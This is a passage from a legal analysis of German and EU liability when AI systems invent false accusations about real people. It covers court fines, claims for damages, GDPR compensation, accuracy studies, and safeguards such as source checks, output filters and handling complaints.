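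The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1966 that these fines resemble punishment and therefore require fault as well as a breach. The fault must be the company's own, so it can escape a fine for a contractor's mistake if it chose, instructed and supervised the contractor properly. But poor organisation counts as the company's own fault, and the company has to explain what it did to comply, since only it can know.

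In a recent social network case, the regional court in Frankfurt fined Meta €100,000 for taking more than two weeks too long to remove posts falsely accusing an Israeli soldier of war crimes, according to Gann (2026) in *Meta soll nach verzögerter Löschung eines diffamierenden Posts zahlen*. Lauwereys (2026), in *Meta fined €100,000 in Germany for delay removing war criminal claims*, reports that Meta blamed internal problems such as language barriers and argued that the soldier had suffered minor consequences at most. The fine suggests that such problems do little to excuse a large company's delay in obeying a court order.

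Delay is an easy case, because Meta only had to delete posts that stayed where they were. An AI answer can come back even after the company has done everything that could reasonably be expected. Suppose Google blocks the accusation against the publishers and tests the block with hundreds of differently worded searches, but a user still gets the accusation by asking a question nobody had thought of. Google would have breached the order but would probably owe no fine. It would be at fault if it had only removed the two original texts, or had ignored a report that the accusation was back. It helps a claimant to report each recurrence immediately, because the company can no longer call it unforeseeable after the report.

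The claimant must prove the breach. A screenshot may not be enough if the company disputes its origin, so it helps to have a witness who runs the search. A judge is unlikely to blame the operator if someone asked the AI to repeat the prohibited sentence. If a thousand users see the same answer before the company reacts, a court can treat this as one continuous breach, so the maximum penalty is not simply multiplied by the number of users.

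The fault requirement makes German orders against AI companies milder than they look. The operator does not have to guarantee perfect output, which resolves much of the worry that such orders are impossible to obey. The Dutch order on Grok is stricter because its daily penalty does not depend on fault. A German order also lets the company choose how to comply. It may block all answers about the claimant, as Baidu did in Nanjing, because an order to stop a falsehood does not entitle the claimant to an accurate answer.

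## Claiming money

A German injunction does not remedy harm that a falsehood has already caused, and any fine for breaching it goes to the state. Victims can separately claim money for financial loss, non-material harm such as humiliation, and legal costs. The first two claims depend on fault, so they are much harder to win than an injunction.

### No award so far

No court in a civil-law country appears to have ordered a company to pay a victim for a falsehood that its AI invented. The closest awards involved other wrongs or other defendants. The Berlin court awarded the dubbing actor a licence fee for his cloned voice, and the Beijing Internet Court made a man pay for publishing an AI-written script about a live-streaming host. Li Xiaoliang asked Baidu for money in Nanjing but could not prove a loss.

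In Germany, the publishers, Campact and the doctor in Aachen all applied for preliminary injunctions. Courts use this procedure to prevent harm while a dispute is open, and they grant money in it only in emergencies, such as when a claimant cannot pay for necessities. It suited the claimants because they had little time and did not need to show fault or loss. They can still sue for compensation separately. The doctor, who learned of the falsehood in August 2026, normally has until the end of 2029 to do so. The case against the clinic in Hamm went through a full trial, but the consumer association sought only an order to stop.

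American claimants have not won a money judgment either, although damages are central to their cases. The Taiwanese news site yam News (2026) reviewed five American and Australian disputes as of mid-November and found no court award in any of them. Wolf River Electric put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, but so far the only ruling in its case is that the case belongs in state court. Starbuck settled with Meta for an undisclosed sum.

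### Financial loss

People and companies can claim lost income under section 823 of the German Civil Code, or under section 824 if the falsehood endangered their credit or livelihood. They must prove the unlawful statement, the defendant's fault, and that the statement caused the loss. The law makes the amount easier to prove. Lost profit includes whatever the claimant would probably have earned in the ordinary course of events, and section 287 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets judges estimate it. Judges still need something to base the estimate on, such as accounts for the same months in earlier years.

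The usual obstacle is proving that the false answer caused a loss. A patient who reads that a surgeon has a conviction normally books elsewhere without telling anyone why. The operator may have records of how often the answer appeared, and German courts can order it to disclose this information if the claimant needs it to calculate damages and cannot get it otherwise. Asking early helps, because companies do not keep records forever.

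Some losses appear only later, for example when an employer finds an old screenshot. A claimant can ask the court to declare that the company must pay for future harm. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH, 2024) confirmed that the mere possibility of such harm is enough if the defendant infringed an absolute right, such as the personality right.

### Compensation for non-material harm

German courts award compensation for injury to the personality right only if the infringement was serious, the defendant was at fault and nothing else can adequately make up for the harm. They derive this claim from section 823 together with the constitutional protection of dignity and personality. To decide whether an infringement was serious, they consider how far the statement spread, why the defendant made it and how blameworthy the defendant was.

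An invented conviction for a sexual offence is serious enough to support a claim for money, but the claim may still fail if only two colleagues read the text and neither believed it. An injunction can also weaken the claim, because courts may consider an order backed by fines sufficient redress. A company that quickly removes the text and tells the people who saw it that it was false therefore reduces its risk of having to pay.

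Compensation is also harder to obtain when a statement is ambiguous. One plausible harmful reading is enough for a court to order the speaker to stop, but before awarding compensation it must rule out any plausible harmless reading, because the speaker can no longer avoid the sanction by clarifying the statement. The Munich ban on the accusation about telephone calls rested on one plausible harmful reading, which might not have supported an award of money. The publishers and Campact would have had little chance of this compensation anyway, as German courts generally refuse it to companies and associations.

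Awards in media cases vary widely. Princess Soraya received 15,000 marks over an interview that a magazine had invented. In 1994 the BGH held that twice that amount was too little for Princess Caroline of Monaco, who had also been the subject of an invented interview, because the sum had to deter publishers from infringing personality rights for profit. A Hamburg court then awarded her 180,000 marks, about €92,000. In 2016 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne awarded the weather presenter Jörg Kachelmann about €395,000 for the newspaper Bild's coverage of his rape trial, which had ended in acquittal. People who are not famous often receive sums in the four or low five figures.

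The large awards are poor guides for AI cases because editors had chosen to publish the material. Renate Künast's case is a closer comparison. The regional court in Frankfurt ordered Meta to pay her €10,000 over the false quotation, but the higher court overturned that award in 2024. Chinese awards against Baidu for content written by people have also been modest. In 2019 a court ordered it to pay a ByteDance vice president 50,000 yuan, about $7,400, over at least one slanderous article (TechNode, 2019). The same year, a dead playwright's family won symbolic damages because Baidu's online encyclopedia had displayed defamatory content about him for five years, according to *Court Rules Baidu Responsible for ‘Defamatory’ Content Published by User* (Walsh, 2019).

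### When an operator is at fault

Under section 276 of the Civil Code, people act negligently if they fail to take the care that the situation requires. Judges assess this objectively, so a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that no employee wrote the sentence.

Error rates show that an operator could foresee mistakes. Bastian (2026), writing about the Munich ruling, notes that even 91 percent accuracy means millions of wrong answers. But an overall error rate does not measure how often a system invents crimes. Internal tests showing that it regularly confuses people with the same name would be much better evidence of what the operator could foresee.

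Companies have long argued that they cannot foresee what an automatic process will produce. An English judge accepted a version of this in 2009, when Google's search extracts put words like "scam" beside a company's trading names. He held that Google was not the publisher, partly because it could not easily stop the words from reappearing. Binns and Edwards call the belief that automated output is unforeseeable the "automation fallacy", since companies deliberately program and tune their systems towards commercial goals. They are right about foreseeability, but a company can foresee a type of falsehood without being able to prevent every instance, and they accept that OpenAI would also struggle to guarantee that a falsehood never recurs.

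LG München I did not need to find fault to grant its injunction, but a claimant seeking money could argue negligence from the same facts, since Google could have compared the overview with its sources and had not done so. The argument is weaker against a chatbot that answers without retrieving any pages, because there are no sources to compare its answer with. The claimant would then have to argue that a careful operator would not have let the chatbot answer questions about people's criminal records without a source.

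The strongest evidence of a company's fault is that it knew about the text from a complaint. After Google refused to act on the Aachen doctor's complaint, the text stayed up because of a human decision. However, if fault begins only with the complaint, a claimant can claim money only for later harm, and most people may have read the text before the complaint.

### Whether release itself is negligent

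A claimant could try to avoid this limit by arguing that the company was careless to release the system at all. The company knows before launch that its system will falsely accuse some people, and it can be negligent without knowing which ones. It earns money from the service, while the people accused have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves. Under German law, anyone who exposes the public to a danger must take reasonable precautions, and a company that cannot make answers about criminal records reliable can leave them out.

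The opposing argument is that negligence means failing to take a precaution that the law could reasonably demand, and that no known precaution removes every error. On that view, calling the release itself negligent amounts to strict liability, as Judge Cason held in the Walters case. German law normally leaves strict liability to legislators, who have imposed it on car owners, for example. The EU's new product liability rules do not cover reputational harm. The Hangzhou court accepted warnings and the industry's usual measures as sufficient care, and neither side appealed, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang.

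The second argument is stronger for a general-purpose system, but it doesn't justify every feature built on one. German negligence law requires the care that was necessary, and a whole industry can fall short of that. A claimant is therefore more likely to succeed by identifying one missing safeguard, such as a check that a page about a conviction concerns the right person, and showing that it was affordable and would probably have caught the error.

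### Damages under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives individuals an easier way to claim compensation for both financial and non-material harm. As the Bundesgerichtshof explains, the claimant must prove a breach, harm and a causal link, but the law presumes the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. This presumption is of limited help with false output, because a company that took reasonable steps to keep the data accurate may not have breached the GDPR.

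The EU's Court of Justice has defined non-material harm in a series of rulings since May 2023. The first concerned Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to predict people's political preferences. One man claimed €1,000 because he was upset that it had predicted he favoured a particular party, although the postal service had not shared the prediction. The Court held that a breach of data protection law alone does not entitle anyone to money, but that national courts may not require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Claimants under EU law therefore do not face the seriousness requirement that is the main hurdle in the German personality claim.

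Later rulings held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm if the person proves the fear and its negative consequences. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could argue that his fear was well founded because the murder story named his real home town.

The compensation must make good the harm in full but may not punish, so neither the company's intention nor the gravity of its breach may increase the sum. In October 2024, in a case about a Latvian authority's video that imitated a journalist without consent, the Court accepted that an apology can be sufficient if it fully makes up for the harm. In September 2025 it added that an injunction may not reduce the compensation. A claimant who already has an injunction may therefore do better under Article 82 than under the German personality right.

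The German decision on amounts, of 18 November 2024 (VI ZR 10/24), concerned a data leak at Facebook. Unknown people had entered random telephone numbers into its contact-finding function, matched them with profiles, and collected data on about 533 million users. The data appeared online in April 2021. One user, whose number, name and workplace were leaked, sued for at least €1,000. The regional court in Bonn awarded €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing.

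The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to Cologne. It held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can itself be harm, without proof of misuse or anxiety. It would not object to about €100 for the loss of control in such a case, but strongly doubted that less than €10 would be enough. The amount depends on how sensitive the data are, how many people received them, for how long, and whether the person can regain control. Proven psychological effects justify more, and the court may have to hear the claimant in person to assess them.

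The €100 is a poor guide to damages for an invented conviction. A telephone number is true information that its owner had chosen to share with few people, whereas a false conviction does harm because others believe it. A claimant who proves distress or damage to her reputation should therefore receive considerably more than €100. Someone who finds a wrong birth date and suffers no consequences may receive nothing.

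### Legal costs

In German civil cases, each side pays legal costs in proportion to how much it lost. The publishers won on eight of ten statements, so LG München I ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' lawyers' fees. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs and of Google's lawyers' fees. A claimant can recover these costs without proving fault, but the other side reimburses lawyers' fees only on the statutory scale, so a client who has agreed to a higher hourly rate pays the difference.

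A victim can claim the cost of a warning letter as part of the damage if hiring a lawyer was necessary and appropriate. The Bundesgerichtshof considers a lawyer unnecessary at first if liability is so clear that the victim can expect the other side to pay without argument, which can hardly be expected of AI companies. Courts can also award the cost even if the recipient was not at fault, because a justified warning spares the recipient a lawsuit. However, it is disputed whether AI companies are direct or indirect infringers. If the company is only an indirect infringer, the first letter merely triggers its duty to check, and the victim normally has to pay for that letter herself.

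### A doctor who loses patients for two months

Suppose a search engine's AI answer falsely states that a dermatologist was convicted of assaulting a patient. She complains on day 10. A careful company would have removed the text by day 15, but it stays up until a court order takes effect on day 60. All the figures below are invented.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees expected for the two months, based on earlier years | €80,000 |
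| Fees received | €60,000 |
| Drop in fees | €20,000 |
| Less materials and laboratory work she did not have to pay for | −€2,000 |
| Less treatments that patients only postponed | −€3,000 |
| Lost profit | €15,000 |
| Two thirds, the share the judge attributes to the AI answer | €10,000 |
| Part of that share from the last 45 of the 60 days | €7,500 |

She doesn't deduct rent and salaries, because she had to pay them anyway. The judge attributes only two thirds of the loss to the answer because another dermatologist opened nearby in the same period. If no patients had told her receptionist about the supposed conviction, she might have received nothing. She gets €10,000 if the company was careless from the start, for example because it had no check for namesakes. If its fault began only when it failed to act on her complaint, she gets €7,500, assuming the losses were spread evenly over time.

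She could also claim compensation for the humiliation. A German court might award a few thousand euros because the accusation was serious and the company ignored her, or nothing if it considered the injunction enough. She should therefore also rely on Article 82, though she cannot collect twice for the same harm. German procedure lets her leave the amount to the judge, which limits the legal costs she risks.

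She has to name a figure for lost income. If she sues for the whole €20,000 drop in fees and wins €10,000, she bears half the costs. On the statutory scales, a first-instance lawsuit of that size costs roughly €6,500 in total, so her half would take about a third of her award.

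## What a company must do to prevent and correct false claims

The dermatologist's award depended on whether the company had a check for namesakes and how soon it acted on her complaint. No German court appears to have listed the precautions a company must take before it lets an AI write about real people. Companies have to work them out from what others failed to do in past judgments and from measurements of how often these systems are wrong.

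### How often current systems are wrong

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured false statements about people separately. The closest studies cover news, factual questions and popular searches.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, together with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. EBU (2025) reports significant issues in 45% of the answers. These include anything that could materially mislead the user, such as poor sourcing, so the share of false answers is lower. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details, affected 20%. EBU and BBC also report that the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in a similar study earlier in 2025 to 37%. The systems tested in the later study are now more than a year old.

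The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews more recently, at the request of the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. That is a fair reason not to treat the remaining 9% as the error rate for ordinary searches, but it doesn't explain why the linked pages fully supported a smaller share of the correct answers.

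Some of the errors were about people. A search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame returned a link to the right page, which lists him, but also a statement that there was no record of his induction.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, which answers part of Google's objection. They ran the searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Oumi had found a third of claims unsupported, but it used harder questions and compared claims only with the passages Google linked to, not the whole pages. Xu and colleagues also found that how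 accurately an overview reported its sources had little to do with how credible those sources were, so choosing better sources would not solve the problem.

A company cannot use any of these rates to predict how often its system will falsely accuse someone of a crime. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 6% of hallucinations are harmful, defamatory or legally incorrect "in some analyses". That category also includes made-up court decisions and an airline chatbot's wrong information about refunds, so the figure is of little use here.

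### Testing before launch

A company therefore has to test its own service on people with common names, people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime, and people whose names appear alongside crimes because of their work, such as judges and court reporters. Testers should enter suggestive searches as well as neutral ones, because the searches in Munich and Aachen contained words like "scam". They should also enter full questions, because Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the others.

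Testers need to repeat every search, since Google can give a right and a wrong answer to the same query within seconds. Someone then has to manually check each sentence about a crime, a dismissal or an illness. The company learns how often its system produces the kind of falsehood that leads to lawsuits, and it collects known false answers for testing its controls.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

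LG München I thought Google could have checked its overviews against the pages they drew on, automatically if necessary. Software can do this before the reader sees the text by splitting the answer into single claims, looking up the page cited for each, and having a second model judge whether the page supports the claim. The service then removes any claim that fails this check.

This check would probably have caught the invented connection between the publishers and the other businesses. It works only if the second model also judges whether the page is about the right person. In the Aachen case, the linked articles reported a real scandal but did not name the doctor, so a model that looked only for the scandal would have approved the accusation.

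Such checkers also reject true statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes a test of Google's medical overviews with a public version of Oumi's checker. The researchers could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the overviews, because some of the others had no citation and some cited pages were unavailable. Human reviewers disagreed with the checker in 19 cases, and in 16 of these they found support that it had missed. An operator should have fewer unavailable pages than outside researchers, since it can store the text its model read. It still has to decide what to do with statements that have no source, and deleting them is the safe choice when they accuse a named person.

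Comparing an answer with its source does not reveal whether the source is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating contest in which he ranked first among technology journalists. A day later, Google presented him as the top hot-dog eater in his profession. Someone with a grudge could plant an accusation in the same way. Facebook and Reddit were among the four sources that the overviews in Oumi's test cited most often, so a company should require a more reliable source than a self-published page before its system repeats an accusation.

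A chatbot that answers without retrieving anything has no sources to compare, but its operator can make it search first whenever a question names a person.

### Crime-related claims and namesakes

A stricter rule for accusations would cover most of the cases that have reached the courts. Under this rule, the system could state that someone committed a crime or lost a job for misconduct only if a court document or news report about that person supports it. Otherwise it would answer that it found no reliable information. Google already varies its use of AI overviews by topic. It says it withholds them on sensitive or dangerous topics, and Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer of them on politically sensitive ones.

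The wording has to match the source. A report of an investigation does not support the word "convicted", and an old report of a conviction may predate a successful appeal. The rule should also protect companies, because otherwise it would not have helped the Munich publishers. Software would have difficulty deciding who counts as a private person, but it rarely needs to if accusations against anyone require a source. Private people benefit most from this requirement because there are usually no reports about them.

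Software can distinguish people who share a name by requiring other details to match, such as profession, town or age. This would have helped the lawyer in Nanjing, whose portrait Baidu placed beside another man's supposed criminal sentence. It might have failed in Aachen, where both men were former professors and had apparently worked at the same hospital. When details overlap that much, the system should use only sources that identify the person beyond doubt, or tell the reader that several people fit the description.

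Checking that details match would not help Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom Copilot presented as a criminal, because he wrote the articles. For people like him, the software has to determine the person's role, such as author or defendant.

### Filters, name blocks and changes to the model

An output filter blocks a finished answer if it contains a forbidden claim. If the filter only searches for the word "convicted", it misses "served time" and wrongly blocks "she was never convicted". A model that compares meanings makes fewer of both mistakes. German court orders also cover the same accusation in other words, so a filter that compares meanings is almost necessary to comply with them.

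A name block stops every answer that contains a particular name. It usually still works when users reword their questions, although they can describe the person without using the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. These included the names of a law professor it had falsely accused of harassing a student and an Australian mayor it had falsely said was jailed for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

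Only someone with access to the model's weights can change the model itself, so a deployer that rents a model has to ask its supplier to do so. Model editing alters selected weights to change the model's answer to a particular question. Unlearning trains the model further until it stops reproducing certain information.

Published tests of both methods are discouraging, though they used much smaller models than today's. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts out of models but could still recover them 38% of the time, counting a fact as recovered if it was among a limited number of guesses. One reason was that an edit made for one question did not always carry over to rephrasings of it. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models on 200 invented authors and then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the standard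 methods they tried worked well.

No published test appears to show how well a commercial chatbot's correction of a false accusation works when users reword their questions. The falsehoods about Bernklau and Li Xiaoliang returned after complaints, which suggests caution about relying on such corrections. When a model invents a conviction, there may also be no specific training data for the developer to make it unlearn. Controls on the output are therefore more dependable than unlearning for most false accusations. A company should test these controls with several hundred rewordings, including misspelt names, other languages and follow-up questions, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

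### Five false answers a month

Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions about people each month, and the company running it installs a filter that misses 1 false answer in 100. The rates in the table are invented.

| Step | Answers per month |
|---|---|
| Answers about people | 10,000 |
| False answers before filtering, at 5% | 500 |
| False answers that the filter misses, at 1 in 100 | 5 |
| True answers before filtering | 9,500 |
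| True answers that the filter wrongly stops, at 4 in 100 | 380 |

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is ambitious. Oumi reports about 3% false negatives for its checker, which would leave 15 false answers a month if "false negatives" means unsupported claims that the checker let through. Oumi measured this on only 25 overviews, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100. To be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than 1 in 100 false answers, a company would have to run it on about 300 known false answers without a miss.

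The calculation also treats misses as random. But if a filter fails once on two people who share a name, it will probably fail on them again, so all five false answers could be about the same doctor.

A court order prohibits particular statements about one claimant rather than setting a permitted error rate, so each repetition is a breach. If 200 of the 10,000 questions are about her, the rates above produce ten false answers a month, of which one gets past the filter about every ten months. But the system has already confused her with somebody else, so its error rate for her is probably far above 5%. At an error rate of 50%, about one false answer would get past the filter every month.

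The company then pays a fine only if it was at fault, and some courts write this into the order, as Landgericht Stuttgart (2026) did in an unrelated consumer case. The company would argue that no filter is perfect. That is a reasonable defence of a filter for everyone, but a weak one after an order, because the company could easily have protected this one claimant more strictly by blocking every answer that connects her with a crime, whatever the source.

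Other people the filter failed to protect could still obtain an order against the company, but the filter would help the company defend against their compensation claims, as evidence of the company's care.

### When a complaint arrives

The Munich judges found that both the publishers' online form and their emailed complaint, which Google had refused to process, counted as notice. A company therefore gains nothing by telling people to resubmit a complaint that reached the wrong department, and its staff should forward it instead.

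The law does not clearly prescribe a procedure for handling false claims in AI answers. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content, and Löffel Abrar advise victims to use this channel for AI answers too. But in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's state media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) consider AI answers normally the provider's own content. They therefore see a gap in the Act's procedural duties, which suit content supplied by users. They propose that state law require AI search engines to appoint a representative to receive legal documents. Such a rule would have given the publishers' lawyer a working address.

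Until the legislators act, the following steps would have avoided the mistakes that the courts criticised.

1. Save the system's records of the disputed answer and hide the accusation while staff check it. The operator is better placed than the victim to know what its system displayed.
2. Have a person read the cited pages and decide whether they are about the complainant. Putting the objections to the AI itself, as the Aachen judges suggested, can help to sort complaints but should not decide them.
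3. If something is missing, ask for it at once and name the exact point. An official record or sworn statement should be enough for an invented conviction.
4. If the accusation is false, or the company cannot support it, stop it in all its wordings and test the correction. If a source supports it, keep it and send the complainant the source.
5. Check whether the same mix-up has damaged anyone else, for example the other person with that name.

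No ruling sets a deadline for companies to act on a complaint. Claimants in Munich have only about a month to seek an injunction, so a company that takes three weeks to ask its first question, as Google did, practically forces them to sue. The month the GDPR normally allows for answering a correction request is too long for the same reason. Pfitzer concludes from Google's refusal in Aachen that companies offering AI answers need a working process for checking and deleting content, and that rejecting complaints about what the answers say about people is not enough.

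### After an order

The company should first reduce the order to its core accusations, such as "this shop belongs to the same group as that company", and block each one however it is worded. It is safest to do this in every product that could repeat the accusation, including products the order does not mention, because the victim could easily obtain a second order. A deployer that rents its model needs a contract that obliges the supplier to help. The company should also keep dated records of its tests, since it will have to explain its precautions if the claimant applies for a fine.

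A company that denies that an existing injunction covers a reworded accusation weakens its defence against a second injunction. In *Haftung des Host-Providers nach Kenntniserlangung eines Fake-Accounts* (2025), a case about a fake account, LG München I held that an existing injunction makes another one unnecessary only if both sides agree that the new breach is essentially identical to the old one. A defendant that denies this cannot also argue that the claimant already has enough protection. An AI company in the same position would have to accept the risk of a fine under the first injunction or face a second. Correcting the answer within hours usually costs less than a fine or another injunction.

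### What over-blocking costs

All these controls also suppress accurate text, and companies have little legal reason to prevent this. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses may sue its operator, but a customer who never sees a justified warning about a dishonest trader does not know it was suppressed.

In the example above, the filter stops 495 false answers and 380 true ones. Many people would accept that for accusations of crime, but few would for questions about where a politician went to school. The filter stops fewer true answers if the company applies it only to accusations. If 300 of the 10,000 answers contain an accusation, a filter that wrongly stops 4 in 100 true answers stops at most 12 of them. The company can also let through sentences that attribute a complaint to its source, which even the Munich order probably allows.

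Blocking a chatbot from answering questions about a name most harms other people who share that name, as Li Xiaoliang objected when Baidu's chatbot stopped answering questions about him. A company can limit this harm by blocking only the accusation, or by blocking the name only when the question or answer identifies the complainant by profession or town.

If a company deletes claims on request, a politician with a real conviction can have it removed by sending a letter, and the company has no business reason to refuse. The company should ask public figures for the same specific evidence as everyone else and keep accusations that reliable reports support. If an appeal court has acquitted the politician, the system should report the acquittal alongside the conviction, because readers who remember the trial need to know how it ended.

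How much a refusal inconveniences users also depends on the service. A search engine that withholds an AI summary still displays ordinary links, but a chatbot without links leaves the user with nothing, so it should at least suggest where to look. It also has to word the refusal carefully, because a message that the company has removed claims about a particular doctor will make readers wonder what she did. A standard sentence about having no reliable information avoids this, provided that the chatbot uses it for everyone.
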